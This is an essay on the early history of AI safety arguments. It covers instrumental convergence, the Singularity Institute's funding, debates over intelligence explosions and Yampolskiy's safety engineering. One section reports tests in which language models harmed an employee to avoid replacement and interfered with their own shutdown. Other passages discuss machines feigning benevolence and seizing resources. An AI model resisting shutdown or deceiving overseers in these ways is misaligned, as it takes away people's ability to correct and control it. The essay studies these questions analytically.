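One can object that the argument relies on two kinds of intelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including thinking about which goals are worth having, whereas Bostrom's thesis needs only skill at planning. The objection would defeat the thesis if thinking well about goals had to change a machine's own final goal, but nobody has shown that it must. Caplan, who was sceptical of Yudkowsky's fears, readily agreed in 2016 that AIs are not "automatically nice".

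A more serious limitation is that orthogonality is only about what is possible. Bostrom said in a footnote that it did not make any particular goal easy to build in. To argue that a paperclip maximiser was likely as well as possible, he relied on the further claim that simple goals are probably easier to give a machine than human values are. He offered little support for this claim in 2012, although it mattered most to anybody deciding whether to build a superintelligent machine.

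The instrumental convergence thesis says that some means are useful for many different goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares this to finding a huge structure of metal pipes and high-voltage cables on a distant planet. You could guess that aliens had built it to make something, even without knowing what, because moving materials and power efficiently helps with many kinds of manufacturing. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and resources as widely useful.

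His claims were more cautious than Omohundro's. He applied the argument for self-preservation only to agents whose goals extend into the future, which excludes the agent that counts today's paperclips. He also thought that software would often have more reason to preserve its goal than its body. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy stops, if another keeps working towards the same goal.

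An agent could even have reason to change its goals. He added to Omohundro's exceptions the case of an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. People change their values too, as when someone who does not much like children decides to have one and expects to love it. More intelligence is not always useful either. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

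Bostrom was least cautious when he argued that agents would seek resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly. If it maximised expected utility, it could go on building equipment to check again, each time for a smaller gain, but only if it had nothing better to do and checking did not lower its utility. A designer who subtracted a small amount of utility for each extra machine would give the agent a reason to stop once another check was expected to gain less than that amount. Bostrom also excluded agents with rivals of similar power, since the rivals might already have taken the available resources.

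He ended with the case of a machine that cooperates with people only while it finds this useful, like the agent that leaves its switch alone only while its owners are watching. If the machine later expected to calculate more decimals of pi by destroying people, it would immediately stop cooperating.

### Whether the drives follow from rationality

An agent that values only the paperclips that exist today can be fully rational, and so can an agent whose only goal is to be off. For every utility function that ranks staying on above being off, there is another with the opposite ranking. Rationality concerns only how an agent pursues its goals, so assuming that machines are rational is not enough to show that they will want to survive. The argument also needs some account of which goals machines are likely to have.

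One approach is to count possibilities. Suppose a machine can bring about any of three outcomes if it stays on, and a fourth follows if it is off. If somebody assigned utilities at random, the best outcome would require the machine to stay on in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes available to a running machine, the figure would be 99 per cent. Recent "power-seeking" theorems generalise this kind of argument, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that they do not support the fears people base on them.

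The toy version has obvious weaknesses. Engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random, and real machines cannot bring about any outcome they choose. It also shows only that staying on is usually better, not that a machine would harm people to stay on. Defenders can reply that non-random goals may be worse. People build machines to be useful, and most useful work takes time, so they are more likely to build the agent that plans for 1,000 days than the one that plans only for today. I find this reply convincing for machines that pursue long projects, but it makes the danger depend on what people choose to build.

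### Whether capable machines maximise anything

Omohundro expected machines to maximise expected utility because, he argued, inconsistent ones lose resources. Bostrom did not accept this in 2012. He argued that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a clever bookmaker and agrees to bet, and that it might sensibly save the effort of making all its beliefs consistent. Bales examines the same argument at length in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and concludes that it fails. Burden raises a related doubt, pointing out that people are intelligent without obviously maximising anything.

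Critics of the maximiser model have a much stronger case against the machine that turns the earth into factories than against the modest claim that capable agents will often have some reason to stay on. The paperclip agent has a reason to remove its off switch if it prefers more paperclips to fewer and can plan ahead, even without a complete utility function. But that reason may not be decisive. Someone saving for a house would get it sooner by robbing a bank, and most savers never consider it because they care about other things too. The machine that turns the earth into factories cares only about its one goal and pursues it without limit.

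Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to answer. They have an interest in the matter, because they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The complaint is unfair to Bostrom's paper, which states its two theses exactly. The charge of unfalsifiability in their title is harder to dismiss, because any number of well-behaved machines would be consistent with a thesis about what "many" agents are "likely" to do. Researchers can still test whether a particular system shows such a tendency in a particular situation.

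### Tests on language models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such tests on 16 large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then carry out tasks. They gave each model the job of handling email at an invented company. In one scenario the model learned that the company planned to replace it and that the company's aims now conflicted with the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took a harmful action against an employee in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

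These rates come from a scenario that the researchers built to leave the model few other options, so they are weak evidence of how often it would take the harmful action in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 also took the harmful action far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1 per cent of trials) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5 per cent).

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 13 models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown might come before they had finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, some models interfered with the shutdown, up to 97 per cent of the time in some conditions. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

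Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought that the instructions explained the result. The models had been told both to finish their tasks and to allow the shutdown, and it may not have been clear which instruction came first. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Clearer wording would not make an agent like the one in the paperclip calculation obey, so this finding counts against reading the behaviour as a drive to survive, at least in those models.

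A language model might resist a shutdown because it has calculated that it cannot finish its task while it is off. It might also resist because it learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fight to stay alive, and it is doing what characters in its position usually do. None of the early writers worked out this second explanation, though Bostrom had suggested that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

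## Who did the work, who paid and who listened, 2000 to 2014

Few people made these arguments, and most of them knew one another. Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Bostrom, who had a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It was funded mainly by the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, and Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked there with him. Omohundro had trained as a physicist and taught computer science before he started his own company. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher with a background in cognitive science, worked with the Singularity Institute.

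Yampolskiy came from computer security. He received his doctorate from the University at Buffalo in 2008 and worked on behavioural biometrics, recognising people by what they do, such as how they play poker. He then joined the University of Louisville, where he set up a cyber security laboratory. He was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, but an engineering school paid his salary.

The group first met on mailing lists and later moved to blogs. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Yudkowsky's posts there became the first material for LessWrong, which the institute launched in 2009. Critics belonged to the same circle. Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove an AI Friendly, was the institute's director of research in 2009. He also helped start a yearly conference on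 AGI, and Omohundro gave his talk about the chess robot at the first one, in March 2008.

### The Singularity Institute's money

A LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate went through the institute's tax forms for 2002 to 2009 and published the findings in *SIAI* (2011). The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and by salary afterwards. The reader had expected to find many small donors but found a few large ones. In 2007 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803.

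The institute's tax filings give fuller figures from 2010. The news organisation ProPublica collects the filings under *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the name the institute took in February 2013.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Spending | Salaries other than executives' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 | $0 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 | $27,083 |
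| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 | $188,729 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $80,257 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $253,532 |

Revenue in 2014 was lower than contributions because the institute lost $129,329 on sales of assets. The institute spent about $4.6 million over the five years. For comparison, the *Timeline of AI safety* lists a single grant of $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017.

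Some of the institute's early income came from the Singularity Summit, a public conference it started in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The conference was free at first, but in 2008 the institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsors. Its programme income reached $295,086 in 2012 and fell to $1,203 in 2013, after it sold the "Singularity" brand to a separate organisation, Singularity University.

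Early in 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. His notes, Karnofsky (2011), list four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. Three more people received room, board and $1,500 a month, and other visiting fellows received only room and board. The staff estimated total costs at about $500,000 a year, which the filings show was too low, and said that Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year.

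This small group spent only part of its time on AI research. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, partly for prestige. Others worked on decision theory and on how a machine could keep rewriting its own code "while holding a constant overall goal". Although the institute had changed its stated purpose on its tax forms in 2007, the staff still hoped to carry out the original plan by assembling a team to build a Friendly AI, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year.

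Karnofsky agreed with the staff that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that this team could do anything about it. He set out his objections at length in a public review in 2012. He saw few achievements that would impress outsiders, and he suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to make something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. The staff replied that publishing general advances could help someone else build a dangerous machine first. Their position was consistent, but it left outsiders with little by which to judge the work.

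The staff cited their supporters instead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas. He found no one and became a donor. Karnofsky suggested that rebuttals were lacking because the people best placed to give them were ignoring the institute.

### Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson did answer, and in November and December 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about what would happen once machines could improve themselves. Yudkowsky still expected the rise to superintelligence to take only weeks or hours, and he thought it could leave a single project more powerful than the rest of the world. He argued that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability, since human brains resemble chimpanzees' brains and are about three times as large, yet only humans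 have learned to travel to the moon. He also argued that evolution never got better at designing brains, whereas a machine that redesigned itself would become a better designer.

Hanson argued from economic history. Growth sped up greatly when people took up farming and again when they built factories, but no single village or factory took over the world, because other people copied the new methods or traded for what they produced. He thought intelligence consisted mostly of small, useful pieces of knowledge, far too many for any team to produce alone. He expected machines as able as people to bring extremely fast growth, with the world economy perhaps doubling every few weeks, but he expected many owners and machines to share in it.

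This matters for safety because a machine with a bad goal would then have rivals of similar power. Bostrom excluded that case from his argument that agents would seize resources. With rivals, one programmer's mistake would no longer determine the whole outcome, but people would still not be safe, since the machines might divide the resources among themselves. Neither man persuaded the other.

Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and Good had not settled either. Suppose a machine makes itself 10 per cent more capable, this helps it find a second improvement half as large, and each later one is half as large as the one before. The machine ends up only about 21 per cent more capable than it started. If every improvement is worth 10 per cent, however, fifty of them make it about 117 times as capable. Fifty improvements would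 take half a century at one a year, which gives people time to react, but only seven weeks at one a day.

In 2026 AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that train their successors. People still direct this research, and its results also depend on more money and more computer chips each year, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributes to the progress. Nobody has shown that it contributes enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. Several companies have systems of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected, but Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens after machines take over the research, and they have not yet done so.

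### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists its 25 members, who were mostly well-known AI researchers. Three of them, Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears (formerly Diana Gordon), had written about Asimov's laws and safe software agents between 1994 and 2001. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was a member.

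The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but they did not give those reasons in the report. The closest they came was to remark that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

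Despite its scepticism, the panel recommended research. Members agreed that it would be valuable to find ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely each version of it was. A second subgroup considered privacy, machines that explain their reasoning, and criminals who might use AI to study their victims. A third considered who would be liable when an autonomous system caused costly, unforeseen harm.

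These recommendations overlap with later AI safety research, though how much depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. By that definition, all three subgroups dealt with AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the definition appealing but argue that it is in tension with how people in the field talk about their work.

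In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers thought differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. If he was right, researchers came to take the subject seriously more because machines had improved than because of the Singularity Institute's arguments.

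### A hearing among philosophers

Philosophers took up the arguments earlier. In 2009 the Singularity Institute's researchers presented papers at conferences on computing and philosophy, with subjects such as arms control during an intelligence explosion. In 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a long article on the singularity by David Chalmers, a philosopher well known for his work on the mind.

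Chalmers divided Good's argument into stages. He used "AI" for a machine as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He argued that each stage would lead to the next unless something prevented it. The last step assumes that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. This rules out the shrinking improvements in the first calculation above. Chalmers recognised that returns might diminish, and critics can see from his version which assumption to attack. He also considered keeping such a machine in a leakproof simulated world. In 2012 the journal ran a symposium on the article, with more than twenty commentaries.

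More venues for this work soon followed. The philosopher Vincent Müller held a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in October 2011, where Yampolskiy presented his call for AI safety engineering. Bostrom's paper on orthogonality and instrumental goals came out in 2012 in a journal issue that Müller edited from the conference. The same year, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection in which short replies by other scholars followed many of the chapters. That December the AGI conference met in Oxford, and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a companion meeting on the safety and effects of AGI.

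All this gave the subject reviewers and published objections, which it had mostly lacked before. The subject still had no place in mainstream computer science. Most of the venues belonged to philosophy or to AGI enthusiasts, and many of the same people appeared in each.

Even in philosophy the position was insecure. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute described its topics as having once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising funds or hiring, and it later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quotes Sandberg's complaint that the faculty had gradually suffocated the institute. Sandberg wrote as an insider, and he warned in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute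 2005-2024* (2024), that it would not be unbiased.

### The field as a community and an ideology

Some later critics focused more on the group making the arguments than on the arguments themselves. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, take a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the same forum. On this account, the community would recruit its members, shape their careers and judge their research.

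Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe grew up after 2014, but the Singularity Institute already worked in a similar way. It ran LessWrong and brought in visiting fellows, and its staff told Karnofsky that the fellows' programme had almost paid for itself in donations. People who had learned the institute's arguments from it then helped to fund its work. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the group's claims, though it does not show which claims are false. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. The AAAI panel was also insular, because it dismissed an argument without publishing its reasons or including anyone who had made it.

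Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, make a more severe charge. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute DAIR summarises on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that movement's discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, who use words such as "safety" to avoid being held to account. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

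Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to speed up, but both assume that AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven outlooks as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anybody who expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever they thought about people in the distant future.

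Gebru and Torres are partly right about the early history. The extropians list and the Singularity Summit show how close the first AI safety writers were to transhumanism. That closeness might explain why they found some futures attractive and paid little attention to the harms existing software caused. But it is not evidence that a paperclip maximiser would let people switch it off. Torres also criticizes these groups for reasoning that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost any sacrifice. Brennan replies that philosophers in these groups mostly treat this as a paradox to escape. The 2011 interview supports Brennan, because Karnofsky said he would not accept such an argument for funding the institute, and the staff said they did not use it.

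Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. They say in the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test an undefined one such as "AGI" for safety. Goertzel had said something similar about proofs of Friendliness, and Yudkowsky never claimed that ordinary testing would be enough. Yudkowsky has changed his mind since 2001 about giving up AI research, and according to Brennan, he and Torres both now want it to stop.

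## Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering instead of machine ethics, 2011 to 2013

In a talk in Thessaloniki in October 2011, Yampolskiy said that machine ethics, the study of how to make machines follow or reason about moral principles, was the wrong approach, and called for AI safety engineering instead. Philosophers and computer scientists had by then worked on machine ethics for about a decade. He published the talk as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013) and reviewed other people's proposals in a companion paper, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012). He and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, then expanded the talk into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, for the philosophy journal *Topoi*. The longer version keeps the criticism of machine ethics but changes much of the rest.

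### What machine ethicists were building

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how they relate to ethics. An autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built it to avoid crashes, though it has no concept of right or wrong. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to decide what to do. A full ethical agent, such as a human adult, can also justify its judgements, and we usually credit it with consciousness and free will.

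Most machine ethicists were trying to build the explicit kind. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program for a common dilemma in hospitals, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons gave the program sample cases, describing how far each choice respected the patient's autonomy, did good and avoided harm, and which choice ethicists thought right. The program then searched for a principle that fitted all the ethicists' answers.

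Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen surveyed machine ethics in *Moral Machines* (2009). They distinguished top-down methods, in which programmers give the machine a moral theory, from bottom-up methods, in which it learns from examples, and favoured combining the two.

### The objections

Yampolskiy complained that most papers on machine ethics only argued about which morality to program. Some authors wanted machines to follow Kant, others preferred utilitarianism, and one had considered Jewish ethics. He argued that no moral code could satisfy everyone because people do not share one set of moral norms.

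He also objected to the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and two colleagues had discussed in 2000. In this test, a judge compares a machine's answers to moral questions with a person's. Yampolskiy argued in 2011 that people sometimes act immorally, so a machine that behaved just like them would too. He and Fox added a better objection, that the test measures whether a machine can predict moral judgements, not whether it will act on them. A swindler, for example, may know exactly what his victim would call fair and use that knowledge to choose his lies.

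Yampolskiy and Fox's last objection was to rules, which Yudkowsky had rejected for similar reasons in 2001. Tax lawyers find gaps in laws written by people about as clever as they are, and a superintelligence would be looking for gaps in rules written by people much less clever than itself. It would also meet situations unlike any its designers had used to program or test it. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that machine ethicists had overlooked this because they wrote about machines with human-level intelligence or less.

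The leading machine ethicists do not seem to have answered Yampolskiy directly, but their work suggests some replies. The Andersons' program did more than predict what ethicists would say, because a machine can use such a prediction to choose its action. This closes the gap between identifying the right answer and acting on it. The remaining difficulty is whether the prediction still holds in situations unlike the examples the program learned from, which is serious for a superintelligence but much less so for a program that advises nurses.

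The argument from disagreement also counts against safety engineering. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a superintelligence whose goals included "the entire ensemble of human values", and people disagree about those values as much as they disagree about Kant's ethics. Even a safety engineer with a more modest goal has to decide what counts as harm, which Weld and Etzioni had found difficult for a program that deletes files.

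Yampolskiy and the machine ethicists disagreed partly about what kind of machine to build. In an interview with MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, he said that machine ethicists wanted to construct an artificial ethicist that would pass judgement on humanity. He was especially worried about decisions over who lives and who dies. In 2011 he had written that nobody needs full ethical agents debating right and wrong. But Moor's other categories already included the implicit ethical agent, a machine that is safe by design.

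Some of the institute's own researchers still used the term "machine ethics". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wanted a machine ethics that would still work during an intelligence explosion. They recommended starting from theories that define what is good for people as what those people would prefer under ideal conditions, which is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. In 2019 or later, the Andersons were still discussing how to build moral machines in *Towards Moral Machines*.

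### Law instead of values

In 2011 Yampolskiy wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding". For the law-abiding part he relied on Hanson, whom he quoted at length.

Hanson (2009) wrote *Prefer law to values* just after a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they were missing the larger point. People who have to leave their country, he argued, look for one where they can make a living without being robbed, and don't choose it by how its inhabitants answer a survey about values. In his view, we should want robots as trading partners while they are about as capable as people. Once they are far more capable, we will be like people who retire abroad, with little to sell but with property that the local law protects. The robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law could protect us.

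In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate us than we now have to exterminate retirees, provided the robots stay part of society and gain power gradually and peacefully. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he told Chalmers that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live in peace with foreigners who do not share their values.

In their paper, Yampolskiy and Fox treated the passage that Yampolskiy had admired as an error. They accepted that law might be enough for machines near the human level. But they argued that a state could not enforce its laws on a far more powerful machine, which could avoid being watched, resist punishment and do without anything that people could offer it.

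The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author had doubted Hanson but came to partly agree with him, begins with a simple rule. A machine that can take somebody's property will do so if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of what the owner could produce with it. If a field is worth 100 to the machine, stealing it costs 30, and its owner could grow crops worth 10, the machine steals it because 70 is more than 10. But if other machines would punish the theft because their own property depends on the same law, stealing the field might cost 150, and the machine would not take it.

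Hanson's argument therefore requires many machines that can punish one another and that treat the theft of human property as a threat to their own. Yampolskiy and Fox assumed that one machine would dominate the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether this would happen in 2008, and the question was no closer to being settled. Even if there were many machines, they could agree on a new law that protects only machines.

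Another LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that trade would be a poor second best even if it worked. It compares what readers gain by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing them. Trade compares worst for people with little to sell, and Hanson expected all of us to be in that position.

Yampolskiy and Fox also considered whether an AI could be made to keep its promises by showing people its source code, which a person cannot do. An early, weak AI might prove that it is benevolent. If people kept checking it as it grew more powerful, it might still be benevolent after the threat of punishment no longer restrained it. But a machine that could fake benevolence would gain even more than one that was benevolent. Yampolskiy and Fox warned that if machines learn to deceive faster than people learn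 to check them, the appearance of benevolence does more harm than good.

### The grand challenge

Yampolskiy saw the new field's central problem as finding a safety mechanism that would be "still functional after thousands of generations of continuous self-improvement" without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that people could check, and Yampolskiy and Fox wanted the proof to cover any upgrade as well. Both papers cite Diana Gordon's work on small learning agents as a beginning, since it had done something similar for simple properties.

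A calculation shows why they asked for proof instead of careful testing. Suppose that each upgrade has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the safety mechanism intact, that the chances are independent, and that nothing repairs a broken mechanism. After 1,000 upgrades, the chance that it still works is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000, it is less than 1 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that it survives 1,000 upgrades, the risk of failure per upgrade could be no more than about one in 100,000, and testing a few hundred upgrades could not establish a rate that low.

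Both papers acknowledge that the challenge may have no solution, or none that anyone could prove correct. Errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, and a self-improving AI would be the most complex system anyone had debugged. A proof about the design would also not cover a short circuit that alters the machine after its designers have finished. Yampolskiy and Fox added that existing decision theories break down when a decision depends on the state of the machine making it, and that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, might prevent an AI from proving its successor safe.

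Yampolskiy and Fox saw one reason for hope in Omohundro's argument that an AI has its own reasons to preserve its goals. It would look for damage to them and repair it, so the calculation was too pessimistic in treating failures as independent. But the AI would protect a mistaken goal just as carefully, so they concluded that it must have safe and stable goals from the start. The mechanism could not be a rule that restrained a machine with other aims. Yampolskiy had not said in 2011 what kind of mechanism he wanted, but a year or so later he and Fox were asking for something very close to Friendly AI.

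### Review boards

Yampolskiy wanted to restrict AGI research until somebody met the challenge. In 2011 he argued that all such research, except work on safety and control, was unethical because the machines could make humanity unnecessary and might suffer in experiments. Writing with Fox, he condemned only AGI research "without careful safety design in advance". This narrower position leaves room for the Singularity Institute's hope of building a Friendly AI, which the 2011 position would have ruled out.

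Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards modelled on those that have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s. A panel of AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. If it might lead to AGI, the panel could impose supervision, limits on funding, or a partial or complete ban. They thought scientists would mostly comply, as they had with the recombinant DNA rules from the 1975 Asilomar conference, even though breaking those rules could have given a laboratory an advantage.

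A board probably could not have told the two kinds of research apart. Yampolskiy and Fox gave sorting mail and checking spelling as examples of obviously harmless work. Burden describes how language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, later proved surprisingly general. In 2012 a proposal to predict the next word would have seemed much closer to checking spelling than to research that threatened humanity. University boards would also have had little authority over private companies, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that restrictions would favour careless developers.

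The two papers also differ on what the danger is. In 2011 Yampolskiy quoted the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people would come to depend on machines until they could no longer switch them off. In the paper he wrote with Fox, Yampolskiy replied that Kaczynski had attributed a human wish to dominate to machines, and that the real risk was extinction. This criticism is unfair, because Kaczynski said explicitly that he did not expect machines to seize power, and people can become dependent on machines that have no desires.

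### Robot rights

Some machine ethicists asked whether intelligent machines should have rights. Yampolskiy's answer in 2011 was a definite no. He wanted machines to be "inferior by design" and expendable. He wrote that they cannot feel pain, or at least that engineers can build them to feel nothing. He also worried that if programs could vote, they would soon outnumber all other voters, because software is easy to copy.

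This claim is hard to reconcile with his argument that AGI research is unethical partly because the machines might suffer. The two are compatible only if engineers know how to build a general intelligence that feels nothing, and he did not explain how they would. Yampolskiy and Fox argued more consistently that machines should have no rights unless they have whatever gives people moral status, such as the capacity to suffer, and that engineers should avoid building machines that have it. They also advised against making robots look very human, because people might then demand rights for machines that had no feelings.

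### Who named the field

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Yampolskiy wrote that he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form "AI Safety" in 2010. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) He wrote that, as far as he knew, he was the first to use the name in a peer-reviewed publication, though somebody might have used it informally before. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy* also credit him with the term "AI safety", which they date to a 2011 publication. Neither is independent evidence, because the first comes from his employer and the second is a promotional biography.

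Yampolskiy appears to have coined the longer name, "AI Safety Engineering". The 2011 paper introduces it as a new term, and no earlier use in that sense is known. Zerkani and Baker's *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering* (1994) has almost the same words in its title, but it is about how AI could help safety engineers.

The claim to "AI safety" is weaker. In 2011 Yampolskiy did not present the shorter phrase as new. He wrote of "a common theme in AI safety research" as though readers would know what he meant. Several people had also come close to it before him:

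- M. Rodd published an article called "Safe AI—is this possible?" in an engineering journal in 1995, as Yampolskiy himself pointed out in a footnote.
- John Fox, who worked on computer systems for medical decisions and is not the Fox of the *Topoi* paper, published a book on AI in hazardous applications in 2000. MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety* (2014) introduces him as someone who had studied the subject for many years.
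- Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring the importance of politics in "creating safe AI".

None of these is a dated use of the exact phrase "AI safety" for the field, so Yampolskiy may well have been the first to use it in a peer-reviewed paper. But someone probably used it informally before him, since it is an obvious phrase for anyone writing about safe AI.

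Yampolskiy also claimed credit for making the name popular, and MIRI was writing about the groundwork for AI safety engineering by August 2014. *Alignment and safety part one*, a LessWrong post by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, gives a different account that does not mention him. According to the post, researchers worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 because the term made their concern more respectable by also covering ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

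Safety engineers already used the word "safe" more strictly. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain that to these engineers a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Engineers rarely expect to remove a risk completely, so they must decide how much is acceptable. *Safe AI* (2022) applies this approach to learning machines and aims for tolerable levels of confidence. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, complained on a mailing list for safety engineers that the features people were calling "AI safety" had no stated connection to harm, and wondered whether those people meant reliability.

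Yampolskiy borrowed the engineers' word but not their standard. In 2016 he wrote that the goal of AI safety was for no attack ever to get past the safety mechanisms, since a single failure of a superintelligence could be final. When the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering met in September 2018, the older standard was back under his name for the field. Bragg and Habli (2018) called their paper there *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*

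## Confinement and question-answering machines, 2002 to 2012 and since

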